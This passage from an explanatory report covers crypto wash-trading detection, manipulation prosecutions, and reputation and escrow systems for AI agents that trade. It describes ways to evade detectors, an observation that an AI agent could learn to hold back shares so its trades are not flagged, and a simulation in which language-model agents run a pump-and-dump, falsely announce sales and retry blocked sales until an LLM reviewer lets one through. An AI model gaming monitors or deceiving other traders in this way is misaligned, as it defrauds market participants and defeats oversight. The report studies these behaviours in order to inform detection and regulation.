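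The method found wash trades worth $159 million. On EtherDelta, 84% of them were wallets trading with themselves, which the exchange could easily have blocked. On IDEX, the figure was only 13%, and 659 wallets made about 213,000 wash trades, often in pairs or larger groups. Wash trading affected 32% of tokens on IDEX and 42% on EtherDelta, but made up just 4% and 1.3% of all trades, respectively. Wash trading on IDEX was lower after the exchange introduced identity checks in July 2019. The checks may have helped, but wash trading had already been falling that year.

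Victor and Weintraud describe their total as a lower bound. To save time, their program tests all the trades in a period, then repeatedly removes the last one and retests the rest. It would still find the loop if A had sold B another 40 tokens afterward, because it would drop that trade. But if that sale had come just before the loop, the program could miss it, because removing later trades never isolates the loop's three trades.

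A wash trader can also avoid loops. In one example from Sirolly and colleagues, 16 Polymarket wallets passed 95 shares along a chain of 985 trades. The first wallet had bought the shares from an outsider, and the last sold them to outsiders. Victor and Weintraud's method missed much of this kind of trading when the researchers ran it on Polymarket.

### Testing trade sizes when there are no wallets to follow

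Centralised exchanges publish trades without account labels, so outsiders cannot look for loops of trades between accounts. Lin William Cong and colleagues instead tested whether the reported trade sizes looked natural, comparing regulated exchanges with 26 unregulated ones.

One test for fake trades uses Benford's law, which says that in many sets of numbers spanning a wide range, about 30% begin with 1 and fewer than 5% begin with 9. If a program invents trades by picking sizes evenly between 100 and 999, about 11% will begin with each digit. A second test looks for clusters at round numbers, which people tend to choose. A third checks whether very large trades become rarer at the usual rate.

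Cong and colleagues used differences between exchanges to estimate that wash trading made up, on average, more than 70% of reported volume on the unregulated exchanges. Victor and Weintraud think that the exchanges themselves probably produced much of it to climb the rankings that attract customers, and that many of the reported trades never happened.

The 70% figure depends on regulated exchanges being a fair comparison, but their customers may trade differently for honest reasons. The tests cannot identify which trades were fake, so they can give an investigator a reason to examine an exchange but cannot show whom to charge. Anyone who knows the tests can choose trade sizes that pass them. On IDEX and EtherDelta, trade sizes looked natural even though Victor and Weintraud had found wash trades there by other means. Those wash trades may have been too few to change the overall pattern.

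### Scoring wallets by their trading partners

Polymarket gave people good reasons to fake volume. During the period Sirolly and colleagues studied, it charged no trading fees and did not check identities. Many users also expected it to issue its own token and give some away to active traders. Polymarket confirmed these plans in October 2025.

A Polymarket "Yes" share pays $1 if an event happens, and a "No" share pays $1 if it does not, so a pair is always worth $1. On 4 January 2025, three wallets traded shares in whether the Baltimore Ravens would win an American football championship. The first bought 63,000 "Yes" shares at 21.2 cents while the second bought 63,000 "No" shares at 78.8 cents. The second sold its shares to the third at the same price. The first and third then sold theirs back as a pair at the original prices. All three ended with the money they started with. The trades took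 less than two minutes and added 189,000 shares to Polymarket's volume.

Outsiders sometimes break such patterns by accident. Two of the "MAY" wallets sold the same 7,291 shares back and forth about 90 times in half an hour, until another trader's order matched one of theirs. The researchers therefore designed a method that does not require a closed loop. It uses the fact that wash traders trade mostly with other wash traders:

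1. Each wallet gets a starting score between 0 and 1, equal to the share of its trading in markets where it closed out a position at least once.
2. The program replaces each score with the average of the wallet's starting score and the current scores of its trading partners, giving more weight to partners it trades with more.
3. It repeats the second step until the scores stop changing.
4. For each market, it chooses a cut-off between 0.80 and 0.99 that best separates a suspicious group from everyone else, and flags trades between wallets above it. If more than 10% of the group's trading is with outsiders at every cut-off, it flags nothing.

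A day trader who closes every position starts with a score of 1, but if the trader's partners average 0.4, the final score is 0.70, which is below any permitted cut-off. Members of a wash-trading group who also close every position and do 95% of their trading with each other end up at about 0.97, even if their outside partners average 0.4.

The method flagged nearly 25% of all shares ever traded on Polymarket and 14% of wallets. The flagged portion of weekly volume peaked at almost 60% in December 2024, fell below 5% by May 2025 and was back at about 20% in early October. Over the whole period, the method flagged 45% of volume in sports markets and 3% in crypto markets.

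These are estimates, since nobody knows which trades were fake. The average score on Polymarket, weighted by volume, was 0.747, so an honest trader who closed every position and dealt with average partners would score about 0.87. The fourth step is meant to protect such traders, but some flagged trades could still be genuine. However, many of the flagged wallets had similar names or sent money directly to each other, which supports the flags because the scoring used neither fact.

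The method also missed the wallet monasa, one of the most obvious cases. Monasa traded 6.7 million shares with its partners, three at a time, but kept at least 3,000 shares until the end, so it didn't close its position before then. Its owner may not have meant to disguise the trades, but an AI agent that lost rewards whenever a platform flagged its trades could learn to keep some shares in the same way.

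### Where the trail breaks

An investigator who follows money into a centralised exchange cannot see what happens to it there, because trades between customers appear only in the exchange's private ledger. Authorities must persuade or compel the exchange to share that ledger.

A mixer, of which Tornado Cash is the best known, is a program that accepts equal deposits from many people and lets each withdraw to a new wallet. This hides the connection between the two wallets, and no company keeps a record of it. If 500 people each deposit one ether, the public can see the deposits and withdrawals but not which belong together. The wallets are easier to link if someone withdraws a minute after depositing, or deposits 37 times and withdraws 37 times.

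Traders can also move funds between blockchains through a bridge, a service that locks up an asset on one chain and issues a corresponding one on another. Each chain records its half of the transfer, so an investigator can often link the two by matching amounts and times. This becomes slow and uncertain when somebody moves money through several chains and splits it at each step.

Private order submission hides a successful trade only until it appears on the blockchain. A trader on Ethereum can bypass the public queue of pending trades by sending a transaction straight to one of the firms that assemble blocks, the batches in which transactions join the blockchain. Many traders do this to protect themselves from bots that exploit waiting orders. The public may never learn about attempts that failed.

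On exchanges where users trade with a pool of assets, a method that looks at trading partners can't link two wallets that trade only with the pool. Suppose someone buys 4.76 tokens from the pool for $10,000, moves them to a second wallet and sells them back to the pool. The owner recovers the $10,000, minus fees. At a fee of 0.3% per trade, $20,000 of false volume costs about $60. The transfer between the wallets links them in this example, but an owner can avoid that transfer by funding each wallet separately.

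### The FBI creates a token

One way US investigators got around these problems was by posing as customers of the manipulators. The FBI set up NexFundAI, a fake crypto company with a website and a token that traded on Uniswap, a large pool-based exchange. Undercover agents then looked for firms willing to fake the token's trading volume.

The firms, which called themselves market makers, allegedly used bots to trade a client's token with themselves to make it look popular. One defendant told a prospective client that the aim was to find other buyers and make them "lose money in order to make profit", according to a statement published by the IRS, the US tax authority.

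The suspects were easy to identify because they were looking for business. CLS Global, a company registered in the United Arab Emirates with more than 50 employees, advertised on a public website, according to the US Department of Justice. Fortune (2024) reported that one suspect agreed to meet in person but wanted $2,000 up front. A market maker's bots made millions of dollars' worth of wash trades and kept running until law enforcement had them switched off, days before prosecutors announced the charges in October 2024.

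Prosecutors charged CLS Global, ZM Quant and MyTrade over NexFundAI. They charged a fourth firm, Gotbit, over its work for other clients, including Saitama, whose manipulated token had reached a market value of $7.5 billion. The SEC brought parallel civil cases against three firms and nine people, according to ForkLog.

CLS Global pleaded guilty, and in April 2025 a federal court in Boston sentenced it to three years of probation and about $428,000 in fines and seized crypto-assets. Gotbit's founder also pleaded guilty and was sentenced to eight months in prison in June 2025, while the firm gave up about $23 million. With these pleas, prosecutors avoided a trial over whether the tokens were securities and so fell under the laws on manipulating securities. Many crypto cases raise this question.

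During the operation, the firms described their service to undercover agents, which gave prosecutors evidence of intent that no blockchain contains. This kind of operation works only against people who sell manipulation to strangers. A trader who manipulates a token for their own profit has no reason to meet a client, and neither would an AI agent trading for its principal. The bots in this case were ordinary software, run by people who had decided to fake the volume.

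### Eisenberg and Mango Markets

Avraham Eisenberg took about $110 million from Mango Markets in October 2022 and soon identified himself. He called his actions a "highly profitable trading strategy" and maintained that they were legal, according to Cryptonewz's *Judge Overturns Key Convictions in $110M Mango Markets Crypto Case*.

Mango was a blockchain platform where customers could trade futures, which are bets on an asset's later price, and borrow against their gains. Eisenberg used two accounts to take both sides of a large bet on Mango's own token, MNGO. He then bought MNGO on other exchanges, which raised the price that Mango's software used to value the bet.

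Suppose a trader uses two accounts to take opposite sides of a bet on 10 million tokens at 4 cents each (the numbers are invented). If the trader pushes the price up to 50 cents, one account gains $4.6 million and the other loses the same amount. The trader borrows real assets against the winning account, withdraws them and abandons both accounts. When the price falls again, the platform is left with collateral worth very little.

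A jury convicted Avraham Eisenberg of commodities fraud, commodities manipulation and wire fraud in April 2024, after a nine-day trial. On 23 May 2025, Judge Arun Subramanian overturned all three convictions, according to TRM Labs' *Federal Judge Overturns All Criminal Convictions in Mango Markets Case*.

The trial judge overturned two of the convictions because prosecutors had brought the case in the wrong place. US law generally requires them to hold a trial in a district where some part of the crime took place. Bathgate, Stansfield and Sohail (2025) explain that New York was not the proper venue for the commodities charges in *Mango Markets Guilty Conviction Overturned on Appeal* (despite the title, the ruling was not an appeal decision). This requirement is hard to apply to a platform that runs on computers around the world and has no trading floor or head office.

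The judge went further on wire fraud and acquitted Eisenberg. The evidence did not show that he had made false representations to Mango, according to Bloomberg Law's *Crypto Trader’s Convictions Vacated in Mango Markets Fraud Case* (2025). Mango's software let users borrow against the value of their accounts, and he had done so, which no terms of use prohibited.

The ruling did not accept that anything the code permits is legal. WilmerHale's *Reversals of Fraud Charges Highlight Difficulties in Bringing Market Manipulation Cases* (2025) points out that the judge considered Mango's design relevant to what happened on Mango, but not to Eisenberg's purchases elsewhere. He assessed those purchases by their effect on the wider market. Prosecutors could still charge a similar scheme as manipulation if they filed in the right court.

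The judge left the government free to retry the two commodities charges. Prosecutors also appealed the wire fraud acquittal, as one of them told the court in another case in early 2026, so it may not be final.

### The Peraire-Bueno brothers and the trading bots

In that other case, prosecutors accused two programmers, Anton and James Peraire-Bueno, of taking $25 million from three traders in about 12 seconds in April 2023. The traders ran "sandwich" bots, which look for waiting orders and trade just before and after them.

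The pool from the first section, with 100 tokens and $200,000, shows how a sandwich works. A bot sees a waiting order to buy $10,000 of tokens. It buys $10,000 worth first and receives 4.76 tokens. The waiting order then executes at a higher price and pushes the price up further. The bot then sells its 4.76 tokens for about $10,950. Ignoring fees, it makes $950 at the other buyer's expense.

According to prosecutors, the brothers used eight "bait" orders to attract such bots and then changed the last part of the sequence. Suppose that, after the bot buys its 4.76 tokens, the owner of the waiting order sells 50 tokens instead of buying. The price collapses, and the bot can sell its tokens for only about $4,370. The bot loses about $5,630, and the seller receives exactly that much more than they would have without the bot. In one trade that prosecutors showed the jury, a bot paid $2.3 million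 for Shiba Inu tokens worth $8.25 (Chowdhary, 2026, *The 12-Second Relay Bug Behind the MIT MEV Acquittal*).

The brothers should not have been able to change the sequence. On Ethereum, computers called validators take turns to add a block of transactions. Most use a program called MEV-Boost, which lets specialised firms put the transactions in a profitable order:

1. A firm assembles a block, including the bots' trades, and sends it to an intermediary called a relay.
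2. The relay shows the validator a header, which summarises the block without revealing the trades.
3. The validator signs the header, which commits it to that block.
4. The relay releases the full contents.

The brothers ran more than a dozen validators and waited for one to get its turn to propose a block. That validator then signed a header with zeros in two important fields. The relay did not check those fields and released the block's contents. The brothers could then read the bots' trades, and they added a different block in which sell orders replaced their own buy orders.

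It is unclear from accounts of the case how investigators first connected the validators to the brothers. Prosecutors alleged that the pair used shell companies, several private wallets and foreign exchanges to hide their identities, so they were harder to identify than Eisenberg was.

The brothers' first trial ended in November 2025 with a deadlocked jury. Some jurors told the judge that they had cried or could not sleep. The lawyers had argued over what the brothers needed to have known to be guilty. DL News reported that prosecutors thought the brothers could be guilty "even if they didn't know" their actions were illegal.

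The argument at the hearing in early 2026 was mostly about whether the brothers had lied to anyone. According to DL News' *Court dispatch*, prosecutors said that the bait orders and the false signature were both deceptions. They pointed out that MEV-Boost was designed, according to its specifications, to stop validators from changing blocks, and that its developers fixed the bug within 24 hours. The defence replied that a waiting order carries no promise about what will come before or after it. Judge Jessica Clarke asked whether Ethereum's automatic penalty for the brothers' invalid signature worked like a rule, and their lawyer called it only a "disincentive".

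On 16 November 2026, Judge Clarke acquitted both brothers of every charge. Wire fraud requires a material false statement, meaning one that could influence the recipient's decision. The bait orders had influenced the bots, but the judge found no misrepresentation in the brothers' transactions, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US judge acquits MIT-educated brothers in $25 million cryptocurrency heist case*. The header did contain false data, but the judge said this data "had no effect on the behavior of its recipient". Neither the bait orders nor the header could therefore support a fraud conviction, and the money laundering charge depended on the fraud.

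Judge Clarke stressed that the ruling did not decide whether the brothers had acted morally or broken some other law. She also noted that Ethereum lacks the safeguards of a regulated market and called it "a trustless, highly adversarial environment with no terms of use". The brothers' acquittal is harder to overturn than Eisenberg's. A jury had convicted Eisenberg, so an appeal court could restore that verdict. The brothers' jury deadlocked, and under the Supreme Court's 1977 decision in *United States v. Martin Linen Supply*, prosecutors generally cannot appeal an acquittal that follows a deadlock.

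The bots in this case followed trading rules that people had written. An AI agent that reads messages might be easier to deceive in the legal sense. If it traded on a false statement that somebody sent it, the falsehood would have affected its behaviour, whereas the zeros in the header did not affect what the bots did.

People chose the schemes in this case, Eisenberg's, and the NexFundAI cases, so none of these prosecutions tested how the law would treat manipulative trades that an AI agent chose on its own.

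### Current rules in the US, the EU and the UK

US prosecutors often rely on general fraud laws because Congress has not passed a full set of rules for crypto markets. A 1936 law bans wash trading in derivatives, including prediction-market contracts. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) enforces that law. It can also pursue fraud and manipulation in ordinary trading of crypto-assets that count as commodities, but it does not supervise the exchanges where those assets trade.

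The CLARITY Act, a bipartisan bill, would create a legal framework for these markets. In August 2026, the CFTC's chairman told staff to explore rules under the agency's existing powers in case the bill remained stalled, according to Orrick's *CFTC chairman directs staff to explore crypto asset market structure rules* (2026). One option was a new type of regulated exchange called a "crypto asset market". The chairman also asked staff to work with developers of blockchain trading programs on ways to offer them legally. Written rules could fill part of the gap that helped Eisenberg and the Peraire-Buenos, whose defences both relied on there being no rule against what they had done.

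The European Union's Markets in Crypto-Assets Regulation (MiCA) has prohibited insider dealing and market manipulation since December 2024. It also requires firms that arrange or execute trades to monitor for abuse and report suspicions. These rules cover any asset that trades on an EU platform or is the subject of an application to do so, even if a particular trade happens elsewhere. A new token that trades only on a blockchain exchange can therefore fall outside them.

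MiCA's definition of manipulation includes trades that are likely to give a misleading signal about supply, demand or price, unless the trader has a legitimate reason for them. This part of the definition does not require a lie, the element missing in both US acquittals. It has no explicit intent requirement either, so it could cover wash trades by an AI agent whose principal never wanted them.

The UK's Market Abuse Regime for Cryptoassets was still a proposal in November 2026. The trade association CryptoUK was studying how firms might comply with it (EconoTimes, *CryptoUK Studies Wallet Data to Help Flag Possible Crypto Market Abuse*). It was examining whether firms can detect abuse around major token announcements by combining wallet histories with off-chain trading records. One possible signal is a wallet that builds up a holding shortly before an announcement.

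For example, the blockchain might show that a wallet bought two million tokens in the week before an exchange announced it would list them. The timing could be luck, but the exchange's records might show that the wallet's owner is an employee, or that the same customer also placed a large bet on the price through futures, which never appeared on the blockchain. The exchange can make this connection only for wallets it knows belong to its customers. If the employee bought through an unconnected wallet and traded the futures at another exchange, each firm would have only part of the evidence, as the brokers did in the split spoofing schemes, with no shared customer ID to link the trades.

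## What keeps agents honest when an identity is cheap to replace?

Since 2025, developers have built systems in which agents pay, rate and hire each other without giving anyone's legal name. An agent that needs a dataset within seconds has to decide whether to pay a seller it knows only by a label, while investigators can take years to connect a wallet to its owner. Buyers rely largely on sellers wanting to protect a good record. That works less well when a dishonest seller can abandon its record and return under a new identity.

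### How agents pay, rate and hire each other

Coinbase started x402, a protocol that lets software pay for things on the web. Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*, describe how a purchase works:

1. An agent asks a website for something that costs money, such as a page of data.
2. The site replies with "402 Payment Required", a long-dormant web code, and its payment terms.
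3. The agent signs an authorisation to pay, usually in a dollar-linked coin.
4. A company called a facilitator submits the signed payment to a blockchain and covers the transaction fee.

The public record does not show what the agent bought, whether the seller delivered it, or who controls either wallet. An investigator could ask the few large facilitators, but a facilitator can relay a signed payment without knowing who owns the wallet. Coinbase relayed about 77 million payments between October and late December 2025, far more than any other facilitator, according to *When HTTP 402 Meets the Blockchain* (2026).

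ERC-8004 is a proposed standard for Ethereum and similar blockchains that gives agents a public record. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes its three registries. The identity registry gives each agent a number and links it to a file describing its services. The reputation registry stores clients' ratings. The validation registry is for independent checks of an agent's work, such as having someone run the same job again. However, Xiong and colleagues found no working version of the validation registry on the main blockchains by May 2026.

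An ERC-8004 identity is a token that its owner can transfer to another wallet. Someone who plans to cheat could therefore buy an agent with good ratings instead of earning them. The public can see the transfer, but not whether the new wallet belongs to a different person.

*ERC-8183* (Crapis, Lim and colleagues, 2026) adds escrow, in which a program holds the client's payment until the work is done. The provider submits a reference to the finished work, and an evaluator named at the start either releases the payment or refunds it. If the evaluator does nothing before the deadline, the client gets the money back. According to *SoK* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the designers were responding to more than $3 million in payments between agents on one platform that had no escrow.

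Escrow stops a provider from taking the money and delivering nothing, but both sides then have to trust the evaluator. *ERC-8183* lets the client fill that role, so a dishonest client could reject good work after seeing it and take a refund. A dishonest provider could also use a second wallet to act as evaluator and approve its own worthless work. In a forum discussion of the standard, one participant proposed choosing evaluators partly at random and making them deposit money that they would lose for bad decisions.

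| System | What it records | What it leaves unproved |
|---|---|---|
| x402 | Paying and receiving wallets, amount, time | Who controls each wallet, and whether the seller delivered |
| ERC-8004 | The agent's number, its owner's wallet, its description and ratings | Who the owner is, how many other agents they run, and whether the reviewers were customers |
| ERC-8183 | Wallets of the client, provider and evaluator, the job description, price and outcome | Whether three different people control the three wallets |

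### How much of this trade is real?

*AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) reports that blockchain-based markets had more than 550,000 registered agents by October 2026. Ling and colleagues counted 136.7 million x402 payments on Base, a low-cost blockchain, between 17 September 2025 and 23 June 2026. These were worth $44.1 million, or about 32 cents each on average. A rougher count for another blockchain, Solana, added 49.5 million payments worth $9 million.

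Ling and colleagues then tried to work out how many of the Base payments went to recipients independent of the payer. They grouped wallets that shared a source of money or had suspiciously similar addresses, and checked whether each payment left its group. The usual signs of wash trading, such as tiny, identical payments at regular intervals, are little help here because honest agents make such payments too.

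| Where the payment went | Share of payments | Share of value |
|---|---|---|
| Back to the same wallet, or round a completely closed group | 21.2% | 54.1% |
| To another wallet in the same group | 63.8% | 16.8% |
| Outside any identified group | 15.0% | 29.1% |

Ling and colleagues call only the first category fictitious. It consists mostly of three wallets that paid themselves 27 million times and all stopped within the same two seconds in November 2025. The second category is harder to interpret because a company that manages many customers' agents may fund all their wallets from one account, and the wallets' payments could reflect real demand. In one large group, though, 337 wallets made 31.6 million payments to a single receiving wallet, which sent 98% of the money back to their original funder.

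A payment that left its group was not necessarily genuine either. Only about $188,000 demonstrably reached a service in the main public catalogue. Ling and colleagues conclude that independent trade was worth between that amount and $20.3 million. Even the higher figure would make this a small market, but the range is too wide to show how small.

Because facilitators cover the transaction fees, anyone can inflate a seller's payment count at almost no cost. The facilitators paid about $356,000 in fees for all 136.7 million payments, or about a quarter of a cent each. A seller with a million payments on record may therefore have had very few customers.

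### What a cheat loses by starting again

In *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (2001), Eric Friedman and Paul Resnick studied the same problem in communities whose members can change their names at will. Any newcomer may be a known cheat with a new name, so established members have reason to treat all newcomers badly until they have proved themselves. This deters cheating, because cheats who change their names must go through that treatment again, but honest newcomers must go through it too. An entry fee would let members trust newcomers from the start, but it would keep out people for whom joining is not worth the fee.

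*Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) applies this idea to agents that handle other people's money. In its model, an agent's reputation has a level, which is how good its ratings are, and a maturity, which is how much recent evidence supports them. An average of 4.9 stars from 3,000 customers attracts more business than the same average from three. Good work gradually improves the level, and continued business builds maturity.

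In each period, the agent either works honestly or steals from its customers and starts again with a poor reputation. Stealing pays if:

(θ − k) · v − R + β · V(after theft) > f · v − c + β · V(after honest work)

Here, v is the amount of money customers entrust to the agent in a period, f is the share it earns as a fee, and θ is the share it could steal. If it steals, it forfeits a deposit worth a share k of v and pays R to re-enter the market. Honest work costs c, including the cost of keeping the deposit locked up. V is the value of all later income from a given reputation, and β is the discount factor.

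For a simpler example, suppose an agent earns 1,000 per period, has a discount factor of 0.95 and has made no deposit. It receives this period's income whether or not it steals, so it risks only later income. If it would then need ten periods to rebuild its business under a new identity, and would earn nothing during that time, it loses:

1,000 × (0.95 + 0.95² + … + 0.95¹⁰) ≈ 7,600

Theft pays if the agent can take more than that. If the market could exclude the agent's owner permanently, the sum would continue forever and total 19,000. Because the owner can return under a new identity, the deterrent is 60% smaller.

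Registering the new identity may cost only a few cents. Most of the 7,600 loss comes from the time needed to win back customers, so an owner could reduce it by preparing a replacement in advance. With a second well-rated agent ready to take over after one period, the owner would lose only 950. Gatta and colleagues leave the use of several identities at once to later work, so their model probably overstates how well reputation keeps agents honest where identities are cheap.

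A better reputation can make an agent more dangerous. Suppose an agent handles $10,000 per period, earns a 6% fee and could steal 70% of the money. Gatta and colleagues use these percentages in most of their simulations. The agent can take $7,000 once or earn $600 in every period. With a discount factor of 0.95, the fees are worth $12,000 in total, so honesty is worth $5,000 more than theft, ignoring what a thief could earn later. For a less patient agent with a discount factor of 0.9, the fees are worth only $6,000, so theft is worth $1,000 more. If a better reputation doubles the agent's business, it doubles both differences, giving the patient agent more reason to stay honest and the impatient one more reason to steal.

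Gatta and colleagues prove a version of this result for markets where each job changes an agent's reputation only slightly. A buyer who sends the largest payments to the best-rated agents may therefore give some of them a reason to steal.

In the model, making a thief start again with a new identity also works better than letting it continue with a lower score, because an agent that keeps its old identity keeps its long track record and so recovers faster. But a platform can close an identity only after somebody has noticed the theft and shown who was responsible.

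### What a deposit adds, and what it costs honest agents

Many blockchain systems require a stake, a deposit that the owner loses for breaking the rules. If the agent in the first example would forfeit 5,000, theft is profitable only above about 12,600 instead of 7,600. Unlike the loss of a reputation, the loss of a stake is the same however quickly the agent can return under a new identity. But stakes work only if somebody can reliably decide whether an agent cheated, and a dishonest evaluator can cause an honest agent to lose its stake.

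The stake also costs honest agents money, because they cannot use it for anything else. An agent that could earn 1% per period on a stake of 5,000 gives up 50 per period, or 5% of its income. This makes honest work worth slightly less, so the threshold for theft falls from about 12,600 to 12,200.

At higher rates, the effect can reverse. If the agent could earn 6% elsewhere, keeping its stake in place costs it 300 per period. With a discount factor of 0.95, this is worth 6,000 in total, more than the 5,000 it would forfeit by stealing. Gatta and colleagues find that a larger stake can then make theft more tempting for agents with a lot of business. In the simplified version of their model, a larger stake never makes theft worthwhile for an otherwise honest agent, but this result assumes that the stake always costs less than the agent's fees.

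Stakes can also reduce the quality of honest work. When the cost of the stake cuts into the profit from each additional customer, an agent has less reason to spend money on attracting more. Gatta and colleagues therefore recommend the smallest stake that prevents theft. Paying interest on the stake would also help. Their stake rises with the amount of business an agent handles, so a small newcomer would not need the 5,000 that a fixed deposit would require before its first job.

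### Good ratings for less than a cent

The model assumes that ratings reflect how agents have behaved, but there is little reason to think they do on the ERC-8004 registries. Xiong and colleagues studied every registration and rating on Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain and Base up to 13 May 2026. They found 173,473 registered agents, but only 3% of those on Ethereum, 4% on BNB Smart Chain and 15% on Base had a valid description that listed at least one service.

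The reputation registry prevents an agent's owner and authorised operators from rating it, but it identifies them only by their wallets, so an owner can leave a rating from a new wallet. Reviewers need not show they were customers, and at least 98.7% of ratings on each blockchain came with neither proof of payment nor a link to a task. During the study, only 6% of reviewers on Base made any payment of the type x402 uses.

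The registry also provides a summary score, which is a simple average. It accepts almost any number as a rating, so one reviewer can move the average anywhere. If an agent has n ratings with an average of m, the single rating that brings the average to a target t is:

(n + 1) · t − n · m

An agent with 20 ratings averaging 60 can raise its average to 90 with one rating of 690. If the registry capped ratings at 100, the agent would need 60 perfect ratings, which would cost 16 cents at the median fee on Base. Manipulation is even cheaper for most agents because they have so few ratings. Even with a cap of 100, a single perfect rating would lift the median agent's average on each blockchain past 90.

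Xiong and colleagues also looked for Sybil identities (multiple identities that one party secretly runs). They flagged reviewers whose wallets got their first funds from the same source, directly or through other reviewers.

| Blockchain | Reviewers flagged | Rated agents with no ratings left after removing flagged ones | Median cost of one rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethereum | 73.5% | 15.8% | 5.5 cents |
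| BNB Smart Chain | 59.2% | 77.9% | 0.42 cents |
| Base | 90.6% | 86.8% | 0.27 cents |

Some of these reviewers may be independent people whose wallets came from the same company. Among agents that also had other ratings, the flagged ratings raised the median Ethereum score by 11 points but lowered the median BNB Smart Chain score by 9. Some flagged ratings may come from automated services that rate thousands of agents, or from attacks on rivals. Xiong and colleagues did not test whether anyone lost money by relying on false ratings. Little money has been at stake so far, since the median agent on Base whose payments they could trace had received 70 cents.

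The registries' designers expected some of this. An early draft of Ethereum's *ERC-8004* acknowledged that Sybil attacks could inflate the reputations of fake agents, and left others to build rating systems that filter out unreliable reviewers. That draft did require an agent to authorise each client's feedback in advance, but the version that Xiong and colleagues studied does not include this rule.

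Xiong and colleagues recommend tying each rating to a real payment or task. The x402 data suggest that proof of payment would not be enough. An owner could pay their own agent from a second wallet, send the money back and use the genuine receipt to support a false rating. Xiong and colleagues also recommend limiting the combined influence of wallets with the same funder, which would make this harder. But that limit would also penalise honest customers of a company that funds many wallets, and owners could avoid it by funding each wallet from a different source.

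### Limiting the loss without knowing who is honest

AgentValve, a system by Zhang and colleagues, limits how much money honest agents can have at risk with dishonest ones, no matter how many identities the dishonest ones create.

In a credit network, each agent trusts the agents it knows up to a set amount, and a buyer can pay a stranger only through a chain of these links. Suppose two honest agents each trust another agent with $10, and it turns out to be a fraud. The fraud's owner creates 1,000 more agents, which all claim to trust each other with huge sums. Any payment from an honest agent to this group still has to pass through one of the two original links, so honest agents can lose at most $20 to the whole group.

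Each payment reserves some of the trust along its route. The system releases that trust if the buyer is satisfied and permanently removes it if the buyer complains. A malicious buyer could try to use up honest agents' trust with false complaints, but would first have to earn trust by paying honest sellers. The damage cannot exceed a fixed multiple of those payments.

The limit held against 10,000 Sybil identities in tests based partly on Ethereum transactions from January to August 2026. However, the system needs an initial group of agents that everyone can trust, and it cannot protect honest agents that extend too much trust to the wrong party. Approving a typical payment would also cost 4 to 21 cents at Ethereum's prices. That is high compared with the average x402 payment of 32 cents, so the system makes more sense for larger purchases or on a cheaper blockchain.

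AgentValve also does nothing to identify the owner of the fraudulent agents, who can keep the $20. The victims still don't know whom to sue.

### Why checking one transaction at a time is not enough

A wallet provider can also try to prevent misconduct by checking each payment or trade an agent requests. Li and colleagues tested this in their simulated exchange. The ten agents, all running Claude Haiku 4.5, could trade, create tokens and send public or private messages. They had roles such as large investor, promoter, market maker and small trader, and started with between $10,000 and $500,000 each. Each of the eight runs covered 72 simulated hours. In four of them, another language model reviewed every financial request and could allow it, block it, or flag it but let it proceed.

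Li and colleagues reconstructed one scheme involving a token called MOON:

| Hour | What the agents did | The reviewer's decision |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | GoldenWhale, the large investor, created MOON, kept 35 million tokens and privately asked CryptoGuru to promote it | Flagged the launch |
| 2 | CryptoGuru bought MOON, publicly predicted that its price would rise three to five times, and privately planned to sell in hour 5 | Flagged the purchase |
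| 2 | HappyTrader, a small trader, bought MOON and cited CryptoGuru's analysis | Allowed the purchase |
| 3 | GoldenWhale and CryptoGuru tried to sell, then announced sales that had not happened | Blocked both sales |
| 49–52 | GoldenWhale tried to sell four more times | Blocked all four |
| 53 | GoldenWhale tried again | Flagged the sale |

By the end of hour 53, GoldenWhale had no MOON left and about $17,000 more in cash. The reviewer had stopped five of its attempts to sell, but missing one was enough to let the sale through.

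Across the four runs, the reviewer marked 2,878 of 5,435 requests as possible misconduct and blocked 503 of those marked, or 17.5%. The block rate was highest for requests it labelled as pump and dump, at 46%, compared with 11% for coordinated manipulation and 4% for wash trading.

A sale by a token's creator can look suspicious by itself, but coordination is harder to recognise because the evidence is spread across several agents. The reviewer saw the current request, the agent's memory and up to five of the agent's recent messages, but not its inbox or the full conversation among the others. It could block sales but not messages, so it could not stop an agent from falsely announcing a sale that had been blocked. HappyTrader sold half its MOON after reading such announcements.

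These figures do not measure how much misconduct the reviewer missed, because the reviewer decided which requests to label. The records also do not show which unblocked requests the exchange carried out or whether anyone lost money on MOON. HappyTrader's cash fell by about $4,000 in the hour it bought the tokens and rose by slightly more in the hour it sold half of them.

The checks may have limited the scheme's profits. In the rising market, GoldenWhale gained 5% and 9% in the two runs with a reviewer, compared with 28% and 65% in the two without one. Two runs of each kind are too few to tell, especially as the results varied so much.

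In another experiment that Li and colleagues cite, Erlei and Meub (2026) found that expert agents could sustain fraud in markets where buyers knew less than sellers. A transaction check would be even less useful there, because the payment for an overpriced or unnecessary service can be entirely ordinary.

Li and colleagues suggest that a reviewer should remember a blocked request and treat later attempts, including those by other agents, as part of the same episode. They did not test this approach. It might have stopped GoldenWhale's final sale, but on a live market the owner could first have moved the tokens to another company's wallet, much as the spoofers split their orders between brokers.

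## Can surveillance find misconduct from behaviour alone?

A reviewer that checks one request at a time can miss a scheme that unfolds over many trades. Market surveillance systems search a whole record of orders for suspicious patterns. They can find crude spoofing and link accounts that one party secretly controls. But misconduct is rare, so most of the traders that even an accurate system flags are honest. Collusion is even harder to recognise, since two competitors with the same prices may simply have the same costs.

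### From orders to alerts

The simplest systems apply fixed rules. A rule for spoofing might raise an alert when an account does three things in quick succession:

1. It displays orders that make up more than 30% of the shares on offer near the best price.
2. It trades in the opposite direction within two minutes.
3. It cancels at least 90% of the displayed orders within ten seconds of that trade.

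These invented thresholds would have caught Cerisano's alleged trading in February 2021, when he cancelled his displayed sell orders two seconds after his hidden buy order was filled. They would have caught his later trades only if someone had first combined his orders from both brokers.

A compliance officer can easily explain such a rule to a trader or a court. But a spoofer who learns the thresholds can wait eleven seconds before cancelling, though somebody may accept the fake order in the meantime.

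Anomaly detection learns what is normal for an account or a market and flags large departures, so it needs no definition of spoofing. Suppose an account cancels 60% of its orders on an average day, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. If it cancels 95% one day, that is 3.5 standard deviations above its average, and the system raises an alert. This method can find unfamiliar kinds of manipulation, but it also flags honest traders who change strategy. If it compares each account only with that account's own past, it misses accounts that have spoofed since they opened.

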